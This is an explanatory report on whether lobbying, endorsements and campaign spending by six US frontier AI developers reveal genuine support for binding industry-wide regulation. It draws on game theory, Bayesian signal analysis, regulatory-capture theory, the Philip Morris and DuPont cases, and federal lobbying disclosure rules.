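# Do AI developers' lobbying and campaign spending show support for regulation that binds them all?

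## What would it mean for an AI developer to support regulation that binds everyone?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The six American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. They compete in politics as well as in AI. Between them, they lobby Congress and the states, endorse and oppose bills, and pay for election campaigns. Lobbying on AI in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic each set a company record in the first quarter of 2026.

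Companies that say they favour regulation may mean very different things. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or an enforcing authority, unlike a promise, which a company can withdraw. Collective regulation means binding rules that apply to all frontier developers at once, so that none gains by being less careful. Outsiders see only a company's conduct, so they must infer from it whether the company wants collective regulation. That inference starts with who the companies are and who owns them.

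### The six developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 as a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust of financially disinterested trustees generally elects most of the company's board, and the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares.

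OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a non-profit in 2015. That non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and it held 26% of the shares when the company reorganised in October 2025, while Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI took its own first step towards a stock market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

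Google, part of Alphabet, trains the Gemini models and sells advertising and cloud computing. It also owns part of Anthropic and is one of its major suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. A rule that slowed only Anthropic would therefore help Gemini but hurt Google's investment.

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and depends on advertising revenue, so bills on privacy and child safety affect it as much as bills on AI models. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls it through shares with extra votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists this arrangement among the models for Anthropic's share structure.

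Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and trains its own models, but much of its financial interest in frontier AI depends on OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11% of the total, in the quarter to 30 September 2026. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the November listing.

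xAI makes the Grok models and belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, under the terms in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put his share of the votes at more than 82%. At xAI, as at Meta, one man's opinion of a bill can settle the company's.

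Because of these holdings, the six companies' political positions are not independent of one another. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Anthropic's and OpenAI's status as public benefit corporations is also weak evidence of what they will do in politics. Experts said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that Anthropic keeps wide leeway to decide how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

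### Why a company can race and still want a law

The usual argument for collective regulation is that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to spend too little on making their systems safe. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together.

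An example with two companies, A and B, shows the logic precisely. Each can hold back, by testing for longer and releasing later, or race. The numbers are illustrative, and a higher number means a better outcome for that company, counting everything it cares about, including profit, safety and reputation.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
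| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B has the same payoffs, so both race. Each gets 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a law fines each company 2 points if it races. Racing against a careful rival then yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back. Racing against a racing rival yields 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 from holding back. Both companies therefore hold back and get 3 points each, and neither is fined. Any fine above 1 point would have the same effect, because without the law a company gains 1 point by racing, whether or not its rival races.

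If A and B could vote on that law, both would vote yes, because each gets 3 with it and 2 without it. Until the law took effect, each would keep racing, because holding back alone brings only 1. So racing does not by itself show that a company is insincere when it asks for a law to slow everyone down.

Something close to this position appears in Anthropic's S-1 filing for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry did so. He also read the company as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A company with the payoffs above would say this, but so might a company that expects its rivals to refuse, since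 it would not have to slow down as long as any rival refused.

The table also shows why it matters that a rule binds everyone. A's best outcome, the 4, comes when B holds back and A does not. Even a company that sincerely prefers joint restraint to a joint race would do better still under a rule that bound only its competitors. Gaining that advantage is one of several self-interested reasons to back a rule.

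### When the payoffs differ

Not every company need have these preferences. Suppose A expects to win an open race, or believes that the dangers are small. It then ranks a joint race above joint restraint. Here are A's payoffs alone, with those two numbers exchanged:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 2 | A gets 1 |
| A races | A gets 4 | A gets 3 |

A still races whatever B does. But a law that held both companies back would now give A 2 instead of 3, so A would vote against it. Without a law, a sincere supporter of regulation and a sincere opponent behave the same way in the market, so only their conduct towards the law itself might tell them apart.

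A company might prefer the race, as in the second table, because it wants to dominate, or because it sincerely believes that AI will cure diseases and that delay will lead to deaths.

The case is more hopeful if a company values joint restraint most, at 4, and would get only 3 by racing past a careful rival. It will hold back if it trusts the rival to do the same. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly distinguishes coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, where they diverge. For a company with these preferences, a credible agreement could replace a law. OpenAI proposed measures that suit this case in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), including technical collaboration and more transparency. In the original prisoner's dilemma, though, trust doesn't help, because a company that was certain of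 its rival's restraint would still race to get the 4.

If American law binds A and B while a company abroad keeps racing, A and B may each get an outcome worth closer to 1 than to 3. Opponents of regulation rely heavily on this argument. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) lists the claim that regulation helps China among the core beliefs of Leading the Future, a network of political committees financed by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The argument is coherent, and a company could hold it while wishing that everyone would slow down. Such a company would probably favour an arrangement that also bound the foreign developer. If it opposes that too, the second table describes it better.

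A game with two players and a single choice leaves out a lot about real companies, which interact repeatedly, hold shares in one another and disagree internally. They also dispute the payoffs, especially how bad it would be if they all raced, and much of the disagreement over AI regulation is about that question.

### A ladder of positions

"Holding back" can mean many different duties, and a company can accept a lenient one while fighting one that is stricter. The positions below run from least to most restrictive.

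| Position | What the company accepts | What it still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing any rule | No new duty specific to AI | Everything the general law leaves open |
| Voluntary commitments | Promises that it can rewrite | Whether to keep them |
| Disclosure duties | A legal duty to publish safety plans or report incidents | How careful to be |
| Third-party audits | Examination of its models and practices by outside evaluators | Whether to release a model after a poor result |
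| Power to block a model | A regulator's right to stop a release | How fast to develop the next model |
| Enforced limits on pace | Legal limits on how quickly any developer may advance | How to compete within those limits |

The ladder and the payoff table together show how much weight to give a statement of support. Voluntary commitments barely change the payoffs. Disclosure changes them indirectly, because customers, courts and legislators can punish carelessness once they can see it. Audits work the same way but provide better information, since the company no longer assesses itself. A power to block a model, or a limit on pace, directly removes the gain from racing. A company that endorses a disclosure law has accepted some scrutiny, which is a real concession compared with opposing every rule, but a company from the second table could make the same concession.

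A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The order ranks kinds of power, but it is rough because a rule's strength depends just as much on its penalties and whom it covers. A yearly audit with heavy fines may constrain a developer more than a blocking power that no agency has the staff to use.

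### Floor, ceiling or no rule at all

In the United States, what happens to state law can reverse the meaning of a company's support for federal regulation. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, and courts can also infer preemption where a state law obstructs a federal aim. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) explains that such aims include setting a regulatory ceiling.

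A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states allow less pollution than the federal standard does, but not more. A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. Suppose Congress requires each frontier developer to have one audit a year and a state requires two. A developer subject to that state's law would need two audits a year under a floor and one under a ceiling. If Congress overrode the state's law without requiring audits itself, the developer would need none.

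All three outcomes involve a federal statute on AI, so a company that wants any of them can say it supports a national framework. In 2025 the House passed a version of the third, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, it would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI. The Senate struck it out on 1 July 2025 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*), by a vote of 99 to 1 according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption by Congress. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, objected that the administration meant to kill state laws without even minimal federal guardrails (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*).

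The June 2026 House draft would pair its twice-yearly audits with a three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three-year limit is a sunset, one of several devices described in a guide from Duke University (2022). Another is the savings clause, which Congress uses to expressly preserve certain state laws or claims.

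There are respectable arguments for and against having federal AI rules preempt state ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it preempts the states, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, instead called for strong federal minimum standards and warned that blocking the states could entrench the industry's power.

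A company that wants a federal ceiling isn't necessarily hostile to regulation. A strict ceiling would bind every developer in the country equally, so it would meet the definition of collective regulation as well as a floor would. Whether a company's proposal would strengthen or weaken regulation depends on how the federal duty it asks for compares with the strictest state duty it wants Congress to remove. If the federal duty is weaker, or if the company names none, its call for federal regulation is in practice a call for less regulation.

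### Where the evidence lies

Several kinds of record bear on which of these positions a developer holds:

- Lobbying filings: the quarterly reports to Congress on what companies and their trade associations spend, and on which subjects.
- State bills: what each developer said and did while state legislatures wrote AI safety laws.
- Requests to Congress: the federal rules that developers have proposed, endorsed or tried to stop, and what each would do to state law.
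- Election money: gifts from companies, and from their executives personally, to super PACs and political non-profits.
- Requests to coordinate: proposals for a joint slowdown, and for the protection from competition law that one might need.
- Conduct in Europe: the positions that the same companies take before a different set of lawmakers.

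## When does political conduct reveal what a company wants?

A company's conduct is evidence of what it wants only if a company that wanted something else would be less likely to act the same way. Almost any AI developer can praise sensible regulation without giving up much, so praise is weak evidence of what it wants. In this report, a supporter is a company that would vote for binding rules on every frontier developer, including itself, and a non-supporter is one that would vote against them, whatever it says in public. Both companies in the first payoff table are supporters.

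### How far one act should move an estimate

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain developer is a supporter, and the developer then endorses an AI safety bill. Suppose also that 90% of supporters would endorse it, but so would 60% of non-supporters, since an endorsement requires little of the company and pleases customers and staff.

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies like this one, 30 are supporters, and 27 of those endorse the bill. Of the 70 non-supporters, 42 also endorse it. Supporters are therefore 27 of the 69 endorsers, so the endorsement raises the estimated probability that this company is a supporter from 30% to about 39%.

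Now suppose that the developer does something it would regret if it didn't want the regulation, such as paying to elect legislators who have promised to make strict audits compulsory. Say half of supporters would do this, and a tenth of non-supporters. Then 15 of the 30 supporters and 7 of the 70 non-supporters act, and the estimate rises to 15 out of 22, about 68%.

The ratio of the two likelihoods determines how far the estimate moves. It is 1.5 for the endorsement (90 to 60) and 5 for the costly act (50 to 10). This arithmetic, known as Bayes' theorem, also applies when a company fails to act.

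| What the company does | Likelihood from a supporter | Likelihood from a non-supporter | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the bill | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Does not endorse it | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Takes the costly act | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Does not take it | 50% | 90% | 19% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate a useful pattern. Staying silent on a bill changes the estimate much more than endorsing it does, because supporters seldom stay silent. Taking a costly action is stronger evidence than not taking it, because half the supporters in the example don't take it.

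The observer's starting estimate also matters. After the same costly act, an observer who starts at 10% ends at 36%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 83%. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and invoke the race with China to get that freedom, so a reader persuaded by it would start low. The collective action problem behind the first payoff table is a reason to start higher.

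### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that costs a company much less if it holds a position than if it only pretends to. Expense alone does not make an act informative. An advertising campaign praising safety, for example, costs the same whether or not the company supports regulation.

If a company that supports audits spends $10 million to help elect legislators who favour them, it improves the chance of a law it wants. A non-supporter that spends the same sum makes a law it doesn't want more likely, and that added harm would deter it from faking support. For the same reason, a non-supporter risks almost nothing by endorsing a bill that has no chance of passing, but may risk a great deal by endorsing one that a few votes could decide.

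### Why five endorsements may count as one

Suppose the developer endorses five bills. If each endorsement were independent evidence, the combined ratio would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and the observer's estimate would rise from 30% to 76%.

But one decision may explain all five endorsements. The company may, for example, have decided to present itself as responsible before selling shares to the public, or hired a head of policy who likes to endorse things. In that case, once it has made the first endorsement, the others are nearly certain whether or not it is a supporter. Suppose a company that has made one endorsement has a 95% chance of making a second if it is a supporter and a 90% chance if it isn't. The second endorsement then raises the estimated probability that the company is a supporter only from 39% to about 40%.

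The same caution applies to different kinds of acts. A donation, a letter to a committee and a speech by the chief executive in the same month may all be part of one plan. Acts are more independent when they happen years apart, under different managers, or in places where the company's commercial interests differ.

### Other reasons to ask for regulation

Companies ask for regulation for many reasons besides public safety. Some companies do want the regulation, but for selfish reasons, while others only appear to want it.

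The best-known argument for suspicion comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry may want four things from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Stigler thought powerful industries usually prefer control of entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

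His own test concerned trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, three measures of economic interest and road quality explained about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Private interests mattered, but they did not explain everything.

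The idea is now called regulatory capture, though Stigler's article never used that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket criticised Stigler for overclaiming. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that even rules that improve health or safety can favour large firms. Big drug companies can more easily afford to prove a medicine safe and effective than small innovators can, and the cost of complying with the 2010 banking reforms drove many small banks out of business.

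If regulatory capture explains a developer's conduct, the developer should ask for licences or other barriers that newcomers would struggle to pass, and take a close interest in who runs the regulator. It should lose interest in a rule that leaves the market open to newcomers.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman 1983) explains how a company could profit from a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals', which Stigler did not spell out. It considers an industry with one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm gains if a rule raises the market price by more than it raises that firm's own average cost.

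Suppose a dominant firm sells 100 units at $10 each, at an average cost of $6, and earns $400. A new standard raises its average cost to $7 but raises its rivals' costs by more, so they cut output and the price rises to $12. The dominant firm now earns $5 on each unit, or $500 if it sells the same number. If the price had risen only to $10.50, its profit would have fallen to $350. Unlike a price war, this strategy can raise profits immediately, without driving anyone out of business. Salop and Scheffman observed that a compulsory product standard may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

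The original analysis of raising rivals' costs dealt mainly with costs that grow with output. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* extends it to costs that a firm pays whatever its size. This is closer to the case of AI, where a safety report costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million. With either kind of cost, a company should favour duties that it already meets and its rivals do not, and resist duties that would cost it as much as they would cost its rivals.

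People seeking private gain often have principled allies. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they remove the legal competition. Yandle, an economist, developed the idea after reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared that he and his colleagues would get rid of them. He later described the theory, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, as "perhaps novel but crude".

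The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory implies that a company and public-interest campaigners will back the same bill but disagree about the details that decide who profits. It doesn't imply that the campaigners are insincere or that the law is bad, since closing the bars may reduce drinking even if bootleggers get rich. One developer can also contain both groups, with researchers who fear the technology and executives who see a commercial advantage in regulation.

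A company may also back a weak rule to forestall a strong one. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes how this worked for American cigarette makers. In 1964 the Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and demands to restrict cigarette marketing grew around the country. Congress responded in 1965 with a law that put warnings on packets but barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. The warnings also gave the companies a defence against smokers who sued them. A company with this motive can be expected to start asking for regulation when a stricter rule becomes likely, to want federal law to displace state law, and to stop asking once the threat passes.

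Reputation is another motive. The study *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* used the company's internal documents to link its support for regulation to a public image so bad that it damaged the share price, political influence and staff morale. An AI developer could also want to look responsible, to recruit researchers who worry about safety, win business customers who want a dependable supplier and reassure investors who fear a scandal. A company with this motive would probably make its support highly visible and do much less where few people are watching.

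Costly acts in support of a strong rule are evidence against the last two explanations, because a company that wants only credit or a weaker rule has no reason to pay for a strong one. They are much weaker evidence against capture and raising rivals' costs, because a company that expects to profit from a rule will pay for it. Such a company may still be a supporter if the rule really binds everyone, but its support will probably end if the rule stops being profitable.

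### Who gains from a rule that starts at $500 million?

Some state AI safety laws place their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although critics of AI regulation often accuse large developers of wanting rules that would crush start-ups.

Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Without a revenue threshold, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. With the threshold, the start-up pays nothing and gains a slight cost advantage over the largest companies. A well-funded lab with almost no revenue could even train a frontier model without being covered by the law. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have little reason to support such a law, so the simplest version of the theory that companies back regulation to raise their rivals' costs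 doesn't explain support for it.

Stigler's theory partly explains why such exemptions exist. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. A big company that tries to burden its small rivals through legislation may therefore end up with a law that protects those rivals.

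But the threshold doesn't protect large developers from each other. A company that already tests its models and publishes its safety plans would pay little extra under a law requiring both, while a less careful rival above the $500 million threshold would have to build a whole programme. The company could therefore support the law to burden that rival. This motive is hard to tell from sincere support, because a company that had paid for precautions out of conviction would also want its rivals to pay. The two are easier to distinguish when a law would require more than the company already does, because a company that wants only to burden its rivals should resist the extra duties, while one that wants more safety across the industry should accept at least some.

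A rule can also affect companies differently because of their business model rather than their size. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that these developers often cannot monitor how people use the models or guarantee that safeguards stay in place. A duty to do either would burden them far more than a company that keeps its models on its own servers, however high the revenue threshold.

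A rule that exempts small firms could still burden them as they grow. Ball warns that thresholds based on a model's characteristics will cover smaller firms as models like today's most advanced ones become common, and prefers rules that apply to companies. A revenue threshold mostly avoids that problem, because a firm crosses it only when it earns $500 million a year. In the example, a firm just over the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, which is a hundred times the giant's share but not enough to ruin it. The burden on growing firms would become serious if legislators later lowered the threshold or added much more expensive duties.

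Salop and Scheffman showed that a rule can raise a whole industry's profits even if it raises every firm's costs equally. This requires barriers to entry, customers who keep buying when prices rise, and a rule that raises the cost of serving one more customer by more than it raises average cost. Disclosure duties fit these conditions poorly, because publishing a safety plan adds almost nothing to the cost of serving one more customer, and exempt competitors could undercut any price rise.

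### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, opposed the first attempt by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), the company argued that the FDA's 1996 rule would force the agency to ban cigarettes, because the rule treated them as medical devices, which must be safe and effective. The Supreme Court agreed in 2000 and struck the rule down. In 2001 Philip Morris published a white paper asking Congress to let the FDA regulate cigarettes.

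The company wanted cigarettes to have a separate legal category. It accepted FDA authority over ingredients, health warnings, manufacturing standards and claims of reduced risk. It would also accept design changes ordered by the FDA if they did not significantly reduce adult smokers' enjoyment. It opposed any power to ban cigarettes or to cut their tar and nicotine so far that smokers no longer wanted them.

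The change of policy had begun in private. In 1998 Mark Berlind, a lawyer at Philip Morris, wrote a memo recommending that the company campaign for regulation to preserve the existing understanding that adults may accept the risks of smoking, according to Landman's later account for the advocacy site PR Watch. Glantz and colleagues read another company paper from that year as a plan to shift responsibility for informing smokers, and with it legal liability, to the government. In public, Berlind emphasized the company's reputation instead, saying in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire* that supporting the bill would confirm Philip Morris as the most responsible cigarette maker.

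The company also stood to gain market share. It had 50.4% of the American market at the end of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. Limits on advertising hurt a famous brand less than an obscure one. Lorillard, a smaller rival, called the bill "the Marlboro Monopoly Act", as CBS News reported. Lorillard had its own interest in saying so, but Glantz and colleagues, who write from a public health perspective, agreed that even a perfect law would favour the market leader, because it would tend to preserve the status quo. Regulation could also help Philip Morris by making cigarettes seem safer. The company's own research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005).

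Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009 with the support of Philip Morris and the leading public health groups, much as Yandle's theory would suggest. The Act requires large graphic warnings, restricts marketing to young people and bans fruit and sweet flavourings, though not menthol. The FDA may set product standards and reduce nicotine, but it may not require zero nicotine or ban cigarettes as a class. New products need FDA approval unless they closely resemble existing ones, and products on sale by 15 February 2007 were exempt. States may set stricter rules on sales and advertising, but not on most product standards.

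The law bound the whole industry, and its power to cut nicotine came close to what Philip Morris had feared. The law also protected the continued sale of cigarettes and gave established brands an advantage over new ones. Glantz and colleagues thought campaigners had settled for too little, because they had negotiated the terms years earlier and a stronger law had become possible after the 2008 election.

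An observer in 2001 could have correctly inferred from the white paper that Philip Morris would back a federal law on all cigarette makers, but would have been wrong to infer that the company wanted the strictest law available. SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*, an entry in an activist wiki, reports that Philip Morris had hired a public relations firm to help defeat a tobacco regulation bill in 1998. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that the company used trade associations and other businesses to oppose ingredient disclosure rules in Massachusetts. A company can reasonably prefer one national disclosure rule to fifty different state rules, but hiding its opposition behind other groups is harder to reconcile with a reputation for responsibility.

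### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

DuPont's case began similarly. The company was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and meanwhile warned of damage to an $8 billion industry, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist them. As the pressure faded, it stopped funding its search for substitutes.

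In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence in 1986 and concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. That September DuPont publicly called for an international agreement to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It didn't propose a specific limit, and it maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. It also said that neither the market nor regulation had made substitutes worth selling, but that with the right incentives it could introduce them in volume in about five years.

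DuPont was fairly open about its commercial interest in regulating CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that CFCs had become barely profitable, while the company expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few firms could make the substitutes, and only government action could create demand for them. DuPont had also experienced a rule that bound only some companies. When the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in the 1970s, European producers carried on, and the American firms lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont's support for a treaty depended on assurances that its terms would not give the Europeans an advantage.

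DuPont favoured a weaker rule on CFCs than the EPA did. The EPA wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. The company supported the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, which required production to fall by half by 2000. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that it favoured this weaker treaty over a faster phase-out under American law.

In March 1988 a scientific panel found unexpectedly large ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont later called this a voluntary, unilateral commitment based on science, and an official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, since DuPont had already turned towards substitutes in 1986. The official's account may still be accurate, because by 1988 the commercial question needed little discussion.

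Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and the treaty has since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), Falkner found that the chemical companies' support was more than public relations. They jointly tested substitutes for toxicity, and DuPont committed more than $75 million to substitute research in 1988 and 1989.

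DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs, electronics makers switched to cleaning methods that needed no such chemicals, and environmental groups won limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which DuPont had planned to sell as substitutes. DuPont argued against those limits because this time regulation threatened the product it wanted to sell.

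DuPont's 1986 statement was self-interested, but it also reflected a real change in what the company would accept. Its interest in substitutes made its support more reliable, at least until the rules covered the substitutes too. Philip Morris had no comparable replacement for the cigarette. An AI developer is closer to DuPont if it has something to sell under strict rules, such as a reputation for caution or better testing methods, and closer to Philip Morris if those rules would shrink its main business.

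Neither case shows how often companies that ask for regulation mean it. Both became famous because a market leader broke with its industry, so they cannot be used to estimate the 30% at the start of the calculation.

### Five tests

The theories and the two cases suggest five questions to ask of any political act by an AI developer. The table applies them to Philip Morris and DuPont.

| Test | Philip Morris | DuPont |
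|---|---|---|
| Cost: would the act have hurt a company that didn't want the rule? | Partly: it accepted marketing limits and fees, but they hurt its rivals more | Yes, though it expected to profit from substitutes |
| Specificity: did it name the duties it would accept? | Yes, along with powers that it would refuse | Partly: a worldwide limit, with no figure |
| Timing: did it act before passage was likely? | Yes, eight years before | A year before the treaty, but with strict American rules in prospect |
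| Consistency: did its private position match its public one? | Partly: it wanted FDA regulation in private too, but concealed its opposition to state disclosure rules | Mostly: its internal review also favoured a limit |
| Stronger option: what did it do when a stricter rule was available? | Helped defeat a stricter bill and opposed any power to ban cigarettes | Preferred a slower phase-out, then moved ahead of the treaty in 1988 |

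Cost here means the extra loss to a company that only pretends to support regulation, as in the $10 million example. An observer should judge that loss against the company's size, because a sum that would strain a start-up is trivial for Google.

A company that calls only for "regulation" can later oppose every bill as the wrong kind. If it has named a duty, a penalty and an enforcing authority, outsiders can check whether it supports a bill that contains them. But a company can also use specific proposals to limit a rule, as Philip Morris did in its white paper, so a proposal is stronger evidence of support if it includes a duty that the company does not already meet.

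The timing of a company's support separates those that help bring a law about from those that accept it after failing to stop it. Endorsing a bill just before the governor signs it reveals very little about what a company wants. Early support is stronger evidence, but the Philip Morris case shows that a company may also act early to shape the law.

What a company did when a stronger option was available is usually the most revealing of the five, because it bears directly on the suspicion that the company backs a weak rule to stop a strict one. But a supporter may have good reasons to oppose a particular strict bill, if it is badly drafted or would bind only some developers. The company's counter-proposal then matters most. The objection is compatible with support if the counter-proposal would fix the fault and keep the duty, but the company looks more like a non-supporter if its proposal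 would remove the duty.

The consistency test is the hardest to apply to AI. Lawsuits made millions of pages of tobacco companies' internal documents public, and DuPont's officials later spoke to researchers. For AI developers, outsiders mostly have to compare a company's public statements with its lobbying filings, the positions of the trade associations it funds, and whatever leaks and court cases reveal.

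## What do lobbying filings record, and what do they leave out?

Companies that lobby the US federal government must file a quarterly report, called the LD-2. It lists roughly how much a company spent on lobbying, which subjects its lobbyists raised and which parts of government they contacted. But a company does not have to state whether it wanted a bill to pass or fail. Two developers could file identical reports even if one lobbied to strengthen an audit bill and the other lobbied to defeat it.

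### Who must register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 sets the rules for these filings. According to the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. The next inflation adjustment to these thresholds comes in January 2029, according to the Clerk's *Notices and Announcements*.

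Any frontier developer that lobbies seriously will pass these thresholds, so the definition of a lobbyist leaves out more than they do. A lobbyist is a paid person who contacts covered officials more than once for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff and senior political appointees. Preparation and research count towards the 20% if they support the contacts.

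A quarter has about 63 working days, so a chief executive could spend ten of them lobbying in Washington without legally counting as a lobbyist. The company would still have to include the cost, such as the plane ticket and a share of the executive's salary, in its reported total. But the U.S. Code requires it to list only the issues its lobbyists worked on and the agencies they contacted. So if only the chief executive discusses a bill with an official, the filing must include the cost of the conversation but can omit its subject and the official's agency.

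### What the forms contain

A registered company must file its lobbying report, Form LD-2, within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It sorts its lobbying under general issue codes, such as defence or copyright. Under each code it lists the specific issues, the chambers of Congress and agencies contacted, the lobbyists who took part and the interest of any foreign entity. It must also include bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable".

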